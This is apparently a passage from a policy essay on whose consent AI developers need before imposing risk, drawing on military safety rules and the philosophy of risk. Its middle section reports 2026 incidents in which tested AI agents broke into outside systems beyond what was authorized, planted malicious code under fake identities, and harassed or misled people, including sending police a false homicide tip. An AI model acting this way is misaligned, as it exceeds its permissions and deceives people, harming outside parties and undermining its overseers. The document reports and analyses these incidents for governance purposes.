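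A range commander may accept a risk above the limits if operational requirements and national need warrant it. The commander has to understand the extra risk and document the decision, "preferably in advance of the mission". RCC 321 gives the public no part in this decision, even though the limits were supposed to be the reason for not asking them.

Range operators will not go ahead with a mission if they know that an aircraft has entered the airspace closed for it. A private pilot who strays into that airspace can therefore hold up a launch, a kind of veto that a town under the flight path does not have.

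Of these rules, NASA's come closest to giving the public a representative. Under its *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), when an activity puts people at risk, an official spokesperson for them and their chain of supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. The examples given are astronauts and pilots, but a note names NASA's Administrator as the spokesperson for the general public.

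NASA's choice of spokesperson weakens the consent given on the public's behalf, because the Administrator runs the agency that wants to fly. A single sentence in a 2008 NASA policy, since replaced, made the Administrator both the final official for accepting safety risks and the public's spokesperson for consenting to them. NASA's current policy (2022) lets the Administrator delegate the authority to consent for the public to other senior officials, including the directors of NASA's centers, who can also consent for people near their own center.

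The same policy waives the need for an official's consent where adherence to a standard or policy already "established" it. Staying within a limit can therefore count as the public's consent. This may be a sensible way to run an agency, but it stretches the meaning of "consent," since a rancher who has never heard of the standard has not agreed to anything. NASA employees, who chose their jobs, may personally refuse any work that would expose them to a risk of death or serious harm that they find unacceptable, but people who live nearby cannot refuse the risk.

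### What a limit needs and what it leaves out

A numerical limit has advantages for outsiders. It protects children and people who would never read a notice, and it does not depend on whether a representative is brave or well informed. A rancher near a launch site might reasonably prefer a one-in-a-million limit on risk to a vote in a county where half the voters work for the launch company.

But somebody has to calculate the probability, and range engineers do so using data on how rockets fail, where debris falls, where people live and how well their roofs protect them. Even so, the Range Commanders Council warns that the 90 percent confidence bounds on a computed launch risk can span several orders of magnitude. A range may ignore this uncertainty if the estimate is below a third of the collective limit. Above that, it should calculate the uncertainty before deciding. A factor of three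 is a small margin when the uncertainty can be a factor of a hundred or a thousand, although the simpler models usually overestimate the risk. AI developers have nothing like a debris model for their most serious hazards, so this part of the approach would be the hardest to copy.

A regulator also has to decide which hazards count toward a risk limit. For commercial launches, the FAA adds up the risks from debris, toxic release and distant blast waves, and its Administrator handles any other hazard case by case. An older rule, reproduced on CustomsMobile, applied the one-in-a-million limit to each hazard separately. Under that rule, a launch could comply while exposing a person to a total risk of three in a million, with one in a million from each of three hazards.

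Someone must be able to stop a flight that exceeds the limit. The FAA can do this through its licenses. RCC 321 is advisory until a range writes it into its own rules, and the commander who enforces those rules is also responsible for the range's missions.

Even a well-enforced limit covers only part of what people might object to. RCC 321 sets separate limits for damage to some property, including wind farms, but its limits for people cover only serious injuries and deaths, not minor injuries, fear, or the income a fishing crew loses by staying out of a warning area. Outsiders probably had their best chance to raise these concerns when the FAA proposed its rules, since federal agencies normally invite public comments. But the agency was then consulting them about the limit, years before any particular launch.

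A risk limit also gives outsiders no bargaining power. In the armored vehicle example, the Marine command got a gas alarm fitted because the program needed the command's agreement. A range whose risk is under the limit doesn't need outsiders to agree, although under RCC 321 it should still keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practical.

The annual limits in RCC 321 apply only to collective risk, which matters most for people who live under a busy flight path. If a range flies over the same ranch fifty times a year, each person there could face a yearly risk of fifty in a million while every flight stays within the per-flight individual limit. A representative for the ranch could ask the range to vary its route.

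## Identifying who is exposed by an AI system

Anyone writing a concurrence rule for AI has to begin by working out whom a system could harm, because there is no debris map to show where harm might land. It also matters whether those people know they are exposed, can escape the risk and share in the benefit, because this affects what agreement they might be owed.

### From operators to future people

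Suppose a hospital starts using an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent books operations, orders supplies and decides which patients see a specialist first.

The clerks who give the agent its instructions are its operators, and of all the people it exposes to risk, they are the most like the users in MIL-STD-882E. They know they are working with the agent, though they may not know its hazards, and it may save them some tedious work. A clerk who thinks the agent is dangerous may have to risk losing their job to avoid it.

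The hospital's other employees may know less about the agent. A nurse might learn of it from a staff email, or only after it double-books an operating room. The payroll office may never use the agent, but if its computers share a network with the agent, a mistake by the agent could stop everyone's wages. These employees can end their exposure by resigning, and they benefit if the hospital runs better.

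Patients are the people the agent makes decisions about. Many will not know that software ranked them, and a patient who finds out may have no other hospital within reach. If the agent shortens the wait, patients benefit on average, but a patient it wrongly puts last does not, and the average benefit does not adequately answer that patient's complaint.

The agent can also harm third parties whose property or networks it can reach. A company that sells surgical gloves to the hospital may not realize that software is placing the orders, but it benefits from the sale. If the agent has open access to the internet, it also exposes businesses that have never dealt with the hospital. These businesses get nothing from the agent and can hardly avoid the risk without going offline.

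The wider public is exposed mainly through the AI model that the agent runs on. The model's developer may also supply it to a power company or, unknowingly, to a fraudster. Nobody can avoid that exposure by refusing to use AI. The public also shares, though unevenly, in benefits such as better medicine.

Most Americans have a general sense that something is wrong with AI, but they may not know that a particular system could harm them. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The highest figure came from a question about pausing or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which probably made caution easier to choose.

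People abroad may be exposed to the same model, but they usually cannot vote for the government that oversees its developer, and none of the five polls surveyed them.

Future people cannot know about the risk or avoid it. They could receive much of the benefit, since a cure found with AI would also help later generations, and they would also inherit any lasting damage. The user representative for a fielded weapon also speaks for future crews, but they will at least choose to enlist.

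### Exposure before release

In 2026, several AI systems harmed or endangered outsiders while developers or evaluators were still testing them. If a company waits until it is about to release a product to draw up this list, it may be too late for people exposed during testing.

In the best documented case, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The exposed parties therefore included Hugging Face and several account holders who had no part in the tests.

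OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the tests to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had approved an attack on an outside company. According to OpenAI's later technical report, on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents' behavior on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. That was the closest anyone came to deciding to accept the risk, and the staff were presumably thinking of OpenAI's own network.

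OpenAI did not ask Hugging Face beforehand because it never meant the agents to go there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved.

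The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a concurrence rule triggered by release would not have applied to it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations, starting in April. Anthropic had approved the tests, but it and Irregular, the evaluation company whose test environment it was using, believed the models had no internet access. Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

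Those organizations had done nothing to become part of the test. One was exposed because Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a less serious group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Some involved websites run by federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic had started the tests and internal work in which the models took these actions, but had not intended the actions. It informed each agency afterwards and briefed the White House.

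Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for most of them. However, one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone in the area who matched a description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip exposed both the police and anyone who fit the description to a false lead.

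Meta's case also involved Irregular, which Meta had hired to test its models. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reported that, according to Meta, Irregular had accidentally given one of the models internet access during a test, and the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta did not name the company affected.

The public learned of the incident from the press before Meta confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Blunt Rochester then asked in a letter when Meta had told those affected and whether it had followed its own approval procedures (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). In a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress similarly asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when it must report an incident to affected parties.

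The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the least excuse for overlooking outsiders, because it deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious sequence, between 25 and 28 July, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it.

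A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One of the people exposed was Sinan Can Demir, who warned the maintainer about the code. SC Media reported that the agent then used a false account to try to discredit him. Before AISI made the incident public on 4 August, it told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted.

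AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The incident report does not name the official who made the judgment. Under the defense rules, a risk acceptance applies only to a given configuration, so a much more capable model would probably have needed a new acceptance.

These organizations published far more than self-protection required, and their reports are the main reason anyone knows who was exposed. But in every case the outsiders learned of the test after it had reached them, if they learned of it from the tester at all.

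### Whose agreement the defense definition would require

For a test, MIL-STD-882E looks to the command or agency responsible for whatever is exposed. If one reads "command or agency" loosely enough to include a company or a private owner, the definition gives these results:

| Tests | Whose agreement it would require | Could the tester have named them beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and the holders of the four accounts | Hugging Face possibly, the account holders no |
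| Anthropic, outside organizations | The management of each organization | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic, government sites | The head of each agency | Unclear, since Anthropic withheld the names and many details |
| Meta | The management of the unnamed company | Probably not |
| AISI | GitHub for its platform, the maintainer for the project, and people such as Demir for themselves | GitHub yes, the others no |

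The definition, read strictly, probably doesn't cover people outside the military, so it would have required none of these agreements. A tester that believes its test is sealed will also list only its own staff and computers as exposed. In OpenAI's case, the representative would then have been whoever ran the research network, and Hugging Face would have had no say.

By 7 July, though, OpenAI had reason to list more parties as exposed. In May, agents had reached the internet and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. On 5 July, the company found that agents had taken control of part of its research systems. It added protections and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again on 8 July. When the tests resumed, a good hazard log would already have included escape from the test environment, with Hugging Face as a likely victim.

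OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications at the time, although another team had noticed some of them in May. The company concedes that early signals could have triggered a faster response. If OpenAI had been required to name the exposed parties before restarting, the two groups might have talked to each other.

Asking Hugging Face for consent could have helped even if it had agreed, because it might have requested the dates of the tests, a phone number to call and a list of any credentials the agents had found. Instead, Hugging Face learned the probable source of the intrusion four days after announcing it.

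A concurrence rule would still have applied only if someone had rated the risk Serious or High, and the theft of a few hundred database rows might rate quite low on the military scale. But engineers are supposed to rate the harm a mishap could cause, and malicious code in a widely used program could do far more damage than these incidents did. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

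### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The incidents show who was exposed in a handful of tests. Saeri, Graham and colleagues took a wider view in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see one another's answers and can then change their own.

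The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility here covered who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch gives the responsible parties poor incentives, since much of the harm would fall on others. They also point out that the mismatch is common in other fields, because the public often depends on engineers to prevent safety failures. It also exists with weapons, which is why the Defense Department gave user representatives a formal role. The study doesn't test whether such a role would help with AI, but its findings suggest a similar need.

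The experts also estimated that, if organizations took no further measures, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. With practical measures in place, they still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

Those figures are far above the military table's one-in-a-million boundary for a deadly mishap. The comparison is loose because an engineer rates one hazard in one system, while the experts rated whole categories of harm worldwide. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts' answers about who would bear the harm are probably more useful here than the exact odds.

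Even those answers are too coarse for a concurrence rule. The category of affected stakeholders would include both a patient on a waiting list and a company whose servers an AI agent broke into, though they would need different representatives. The five-year horizon leaves out nearly all future people. The study also asked experts who was vulnerable, and some of the people exposed might have answered differently.

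### People a developer can name and people it can only describe

A hospital can identify its clerks and other employees from a staff list, and its suppliers from its accounts. It can identify the patients now waiting, but not those who will fall ill next year. A hazard log can list the public and future people only as a population, perhaps with an estimated size.

Third parties online are harder to identify in advance. Each of the organizations in Anthropic's tests had an owner who could have answered a request, but nobody knew which owner to ask until after the intrusion. Third parties may also be in another country. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had confirmed an incident in which agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. The wiki's owner would not have been on any sensible list of people to consult before the agents started work.

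A developer can shorten the list of people exposed by limiting what an agent can reach. If a test needs software from ten websites, the tester can block the rest of the internet and ask the ten owners for consent. AISI is now building finer controls of this kind and says it will require a positive reason for any internet access. Limiting access makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker would not be confined to ten sites.

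Limits on access can also fail. OpenAI had restricted its agents to an internal service for installing software, but they still reached Hugging Face. So a developer would need to ask the ten owners and also record a risk to everyone else online, whom it cannot ask individually.

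## Whether every exposed person must consent

A developer that cannot ask everyone online for consent can either call off its test or risk harming people who never agreed to it. Philosophers have debated this choice for decades, usually using cars, factories and nuclear waste as examples. Some think nobody may impose a serious risk on a person without that person's agreement. Others would accept compensation, a fair vote or a good enough justification instead. If the first group is right, people exposed to a serious risk are owed more than the concurrence of even a conscientious user representative.

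### The case for asking first

Consent is most firmly established in medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the belief that the doctor knows best gave way over the twentieth century to an ethos that puts patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". A doctor who secretly gives a patient an experimental drug wrongs the patient even if the drug works.

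The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this thought beyond medicine in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He pictured a boundary around each person, set by that person's rights. Others may cross it with that person's consent, but Nozick asked why they need consent if they are willing to pay for the harm afterwards.

One reason to require consent is that it lets people negotiate the price. Suppose a film crew would pay up to $5,000 to use a woman's house for a day, and she would accept anything over $1,000. If the crew uses the house while she is away and leaves $1,000 on the table, she is no worse off, but the crew has kept the entire gain from the deal. If the crew had to ask first, she could have held out for $3,000. The Marine command in the armored vehicle example got its gas alarm in much the same way.

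Another reason is fear. Nozick imagined a man who announces that he may break your arm within the next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even someone who thinks $2,000 is fair for a broken arm would spend the month afraid. If the law allowed such attacks, people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no particular attacker would owe them anything. This fits AI fairly well, since a person can dread a catastrophe for years and never have a claim against anyone. Nozick admitted, though, that people who grew up among random dangers might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for a ban.

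Utilitarians judge acts by their total benefits and harms, so they can count the fear as a harm, but they have no separate objection to the lack of consent. Most people see a large moral difference between taking on a serious danger yourself for some gain and putting someone else in the same danger for the same gain, but utilitarians see none, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out.

### Toasters, trains and a thousand signatures

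Almost everything people do puts someone at risk. A driver might hit a pedestrian, an airliner might crash into a house, and a man making toast might start a fire that kills his neighbor. If people had a right not to be put at risk without their consent, ordinary life would be impossible, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

One option is to require consent only above some level of risk. Nozick considered a limit on expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but he could not find a principled place to set it. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit would have to be about a penny. If one values a life at $10 million, a one in a billion chance of killing someone is an expected harm of a penny, and many car journeys would exceed the limit.

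He also noticed that probability alone does not explain what people allow. A railway can expose passersby to as much danger as a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers. Societies allow the railway but not the game because only the railway is valuable. This complicates Stuart Russell's comparison between AI and Russian roulette, because AI companies would say that their work is valuable, like the railway.

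Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, addressed the problem by imagining that she turned on her kitchen stove and, through a freak accident, killed her neighbor. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. The neighbor's family could then complain about the death without anyone having to prohibit the use of stoves.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek rejects Thomson's reliance on how things actually turn out, according to a Jotwell review of his book on imposing risk. People need to know what they may do before they do it, so Oberdiek goes by the evidence a reasonable person would have, including what they would have learned by investigating with reasonable care. On this view, an AI developer could not excuse a break-in by saying nobody knew the test had internet access if a reasonable check would have revealed it.

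Later writers have tried to work out which risks need consent. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, assumes that only some risks do. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that the people who impose risks have rights too, so a driver's freedom has to count alongside a pedestrian's safety. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the two main ways to avoid paralysis, a threshold and compensation, and finds difficulties with both.

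The military requires user representative concurrence only for risks above a threshold. A threshold high enough to exempt cars and toasters would probably still cover an AI release that might kill a great many people, and the number of signatures needed from those exposed would then be a separate problem.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a proposed plant, and each has a 99% chance of agreeing to it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With 69 people, the chance is about one half. For an even chance of unanimous agreement among 8 billion people, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below about one in 11 billion.

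People's answers are not independent, since a persuasive safety case could win over most doubters at once and a scandal could lose them. But requiring unanimity also gives each person a reason to refuse. Someone who would happily live near the plant for nothing might hold out for a new car once they realize the project depends on their signature.

### Why a patient's consent is a poor model for a town's

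Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that engineers and planners should not borrow the medical rule of informed consent. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but nobody can list exactly who a chemical plant might affect. A patient who refuses an operation mostly bears the consequences alone, whereas a farmer who vetoes a flood barrier also leaves the neighbors unprotected. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, similarly notes that a medical decision typically involves one patient, and compares medicine and technology by their aims and by how much is known about their risks.

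Hansson's most useful objection is that informed consent comes too late, when people can only accept or reject an option that somebody else has already designed. A town that wanted a flood barrier half a mile upstream of the proposed site, for example, might have to choose between a badly placed barrier and none. He would rather involve people during the design. If an AI developer asks for agreement the week before a release, people can influence little beyond the release date.

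Consent can also be a poor guide even when people give it. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who has written extensively about nuclear waste and other involuntary public risks, observed that the people best able to give free and informed consent to a dangerous facility usually refuse. The communities that accept one often do so because they badly need the jobs. Future generations, who will live with nuclear waste longest, cannot be asked. Her observation is a good reason to distrust some agreements but a weaker reason to overrule them. Officials who reject a town's agreement because the town is poor may deprive it of jobs it needs.

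In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies this debate to AI. He describes a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives Häggström believed were at stake in the then-upcoming release of GPT-5. Häggström accepts Hansson's point that giving each of them a veto would halt technological progress. He instead asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it.

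### Payment, imagined agreement and fair procedures

Nozick himself allowed some exceptions to the consent requirement. He was inclined to let people act without consent and compensate the victim afterwards if they could not find out beforehand who the victim would be, or if the search would cost more than the activity was worth. He did not extend this to acts that people dread. The account holders whom OpenAI's agents reached might fall under this exception, because OpenAI could not have named them beforehand. OpenAI would then owe them compensation for any losses.

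He saw three options for a risky act. A society can forbid it, allow it if those who do it pay the people actually harmed, or allow it if they pay everyone they put at risk. Paying everyone is fairest where the harm is death, since the dead cannot collect, but the administration and the total payment would both be enormous. With a life again valued at $10 million, a one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth comes to $10 a person, or $80 billion in total. At one in a thousand, the developer would owe $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

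The developer would have to pay compensation in advance, because extinction would leave no courts to award it and no heirs to receive it. Smaller disasters could also cause more harm than any company can repair. Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Under her principle, an AI company could not avoid asking for consent by promising to pay for damage it could never repair.

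Nozick also did not think that people stopped from taking such risks necessarily deserve compensation. If neighbors forbid a factory owner to use an efficient but very dangerous process, they do not have to make up the owner's lost profits.

Other philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, which is agreement that people would have given. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because nearly anyone would want them to. This reasoning works in the emergency room partly because the patient cannot answer. The public can answer, so a developer who relied on hypothetical consent would have to explain why the wary responses in the polls that Hendrix compared did not count. The developer could say that the respondents knew little about the benefits, but somebody would still have to decide what well-informed people would want, and a developer is badly placed to do that.

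People can also consent to a way of making decisions and then accept results they dislike, an idea Douglas MacLean explored in the 1980s in his work on centralized decisions about risk. A voter who loses a referendum on a dam has a weaker complaint than someone who first learns of the dam when construction begins. The idea is attractive for AI because people who lose a decision still have a say in it. But it requires a procedure that people have some reason to regard as their own. The Truthdig opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that the AI companies have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots. An American election would not establish that Kenyans or Germans consent, and who could speak for them is a separate, difficult question.

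The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a different approach, in which people would willingly let others impose normal risks on them in return for the right to do the same. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and all of them get to use the roads. Nozick objected that a child who is run over has borne the risk without ever getting the benefit of imposing it.

Hansson's theory is a more demanding version of this exchange. He starts from the presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, but allows exposure that is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. Most road traffic probably meets this condition. The risk from a cyber-capable AI model is harder to justify, because a small business with no interest in AI may have to defend its servers against the model and cannot impose a comparable risk on the developer. If the developer answers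 that the business's owner will benefit from better medicine, Hansson's theory would require it to show that the medicine reaches people like the owner and that the system's burdens are fairly shared.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because nobody can learn all its effects in a laboratory. He replaces individual consent with a list of conditions. The experimenters should contain the hazards and scale up gradually. They should inform the people involved, give them some influence, let them withdraw, and get approval from a democratically legitimate body. AI companies could meet several of these conditions now, but they can't easily offer withdrawal to people who never signed up.

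### A justification for each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right only if one can justify it to every person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time without adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. When an act imposes risk, they have to decide whether to judge complaints by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to people in the end (*ex post*).

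Johann Frick, a contractualist, looks at each person's prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view using Frick's case of a million children who have a fatal virus. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralyzed leg. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health scores 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, each child would score 8 with the first vaccine and have an expected score of 9.99 with the riskier one.

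About 1,000 children will die if the doctors choose the riskier vaccine. Frick thinks they should still choose it, because they can tell every family, including the bereaved, that they did what was best for that family's child on the information they had. He would not allow a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom the doctors could name, because the doctors could not say that to those children's parents. The same reasoning can justify roads and airliners even if nobody has consented to them, provided that each person's prospects are better with them than without.

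Rüger objects with a harsher case, in which a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages with permanent scars and a score of 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist has to save her, because her complaint is far stronger than anyone else's.

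If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each then has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick would therefore have to let the hostage in the ordinary box die. Rüger cannot see how making the boxes opaque could make that right, and it is hard to disagree.

The case is uncomfortable when applied to AI because a developer that does not know whom its model will hurt can describe the harm as a small risk to everybody, and so benefit from its ignorance. Frick limits this excuse by allowing people to stop gathering information only when the burden of continuing justifies it, so a developer that skipped an easy check could not rely on his argument.

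Frick also concedes that his view sometimes goes too far. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than cut the risk of death for 100 others from 3 percent to 1 percent, even though cutting the risk would save two lives on average. With 1,000 others it would save 20 on average, and Frick agrees that at some such number reducing the risk should take priority over the rescue. To allow for this, he adds a separate concern for the total loss of life, which Rüger considers ad hoc.

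A further difficulty is compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's kind of contractualist cannot explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice deserve it. If a risk was fully justified to a man before it injured him, it is unclear what he can still demand, though most people would think he could demand quite a lot.

Despite these problems, the approach can still be strict. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp derives from it a rule that regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if they can expect it to leave nobody worse off. An activity can meet this test by following strict safety standards. A regulator who only compared total benefits with total costs would permit many activities that fail it.

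### When everyone would die together

The vaccine case assumes that the children's fates are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1 percent chance that the whole batch is bad and all one million children die. Each child's chance of death is the same as before, so Frick's calculation gives the same answer, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000.

Contractualists who look at outcomes might find the bad batch easier to justify. Rüger says they should consider how likely it is that somebody will have a grave complaint. With independent risks a death is almost certain, but with a bad batch there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies. Yet many people would find the possible loss of every child much worse than a few scattered deaths, as the Range Commanders Council does when it sets a separate limit for catastrophes. A theory that considers only individual complaints has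 trouble explaining that judgment.

This matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier writing did much to popularize the fear of superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that launching it could be in the interest of people now alive even if it might kill them all. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more if they survive its launch, because it would cure aging. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be about 33 percent.

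These are break-even points for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting risks that high. The model leaves out future generations, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that a full judgment would have to consider other important factors. When he assumes that safety research lowers the danger over time, the best plan is often to wait, though usually for less than ten years. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström still counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

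Averages also hide disagreement between the people at risk. Suppose an old woman has five years left and a child has 70, and a launch would add 20 years to each life but carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. The woman's expected years rise from 5 to 12.5, while the child's fall from 70 to 45. A follower of Frick would have to compare the child's loss of 25 expected years from a launch with the woman's loss of 7.5 without one, and side with the child. A person too poor to get the life-extending treatment would lose from a launch at any risk above zero.

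At a 10 percent risk, the child would also gain, with 81 expected years. At 30 percent, the child would have 63 and lose again. The argument therefore depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that when lab researchers put the chance of doom at 10 percent, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

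Any limit on acceptable risk also has to cover more than one release. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity's chance of survival falls below one half.

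Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with a heart patient who must choose between dangerous surgery and a slow decline. The surgery comparison represents the benefits better, but it also brings back the question of consent. A surgeon who is certain that an operation will lengthen a patient's life must still ask, and the patient may refuse for reasons unrelated to life expectancy.

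Bostrom could reply that refusing the gamble also harms people. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would gladly take it. He sees a choice between two sets of risks, whereas Nozick would distinguish killing people who did not agree from failing to invent a cure in time. How strong someone finds Bostrom's case depends on how much that difference matters to them, and people who think it matters a great deal will want permission even for a good bet.

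### Whether anyone could understand enough to agree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that the public cannot give such consent. Consent has to be informed, and nobody can tell the public what it would be agreeing to because nobody can explain or predict what an advanced AI system will do. He concludes that building such a system is an unethical experiment on 8 billion people.

Yampolskiy's premises come from his technical work. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that the AI control problem is unsolvable and that developers can hope to make systems safer but never completely safe. The Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on the same work to argue that current safety efforts will fail.

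The argument from consent may rule out too much. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug do not know what it will do to them, and neither do the doctors. Passengers on a commercial spacecraft sign consent forms under similar uncertainty. People can evidently consent to uncertainty if they know it exists and roughly how bad the outcome could be. A developer that cannot predict a model's next sentence might still be able to show which networks the model can reach, which could help people judge how much harm it could do.

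Yampolskiy has a fair answer. The worst outcome of a drug trial is the death of a few volunteers, who chose to take part and can usually leave. A developer that cannot rule out human extinction would have to say so on its disclosure form. People could understand that short, alarming form, and most would presumably decline to sign. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect the public to refuse than to conclude that consent is impossible. People also need much less information to refuse a risk than to accept one.

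### What each view would require

The table applies these views to an AI release that carries a Serious or High risk to the public.

| View | What the developer would need | Would a representative's concurrence be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A strict right not to be put at risk | Consent from each exposed person | No, unless each person had appointed the representative |
| Nozick | Consent from those it can ask at a bearable cost, and compensation for others if the act is not one people dread | Only for people who had appointed the representative |
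| Consent to a procedure | A decision under rules that the exposed people accept | Yes, if those rules provide for it |
| Hansson's fair exchange | A fair system of shared risks that benefits each exposed person | No, but it could give people influence over the system |
| Frick's contractualism | A justification to each person from that person's own prospects | Not required |
| Yampolskiy | Nothing would do, because nobody can be properly informed | No |

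Someone who requires only a justification, not consent, still has a practical reason to want a representative. The justification depends on estimates of the danger, who would benefit and what would be lost by delaying, and the developer currently makes most of those estimates. A representative could ask why the risk is estimated at 10 percent rather than 30, and could insist on seeing what would happen to a child as well as to the average person.

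The hospital can meet several of these demands for its booking agent. It can ask each clerk for consent, let patients choose to have a person schedule their care, and show that the agent shortens the wait for people with rare conditions as well as for the majority. The developer of a model that might endanger everyone can't get consent from each person. It would have to rely on a procedure that can bind people who disagree, or on a justification that holds for those with the least to gain.

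## Choosing who speaks for the public, and at what rank

A user representative must match the rank of the official who accepts the risk, so anyone writing a similar rule for AI has to find out who accepts the risk now. The chief executive accepts it at two of the three leading American companies, and none of the three has to get agreement from a representative of the people exposed.

### Who accepts the risk at AI companies

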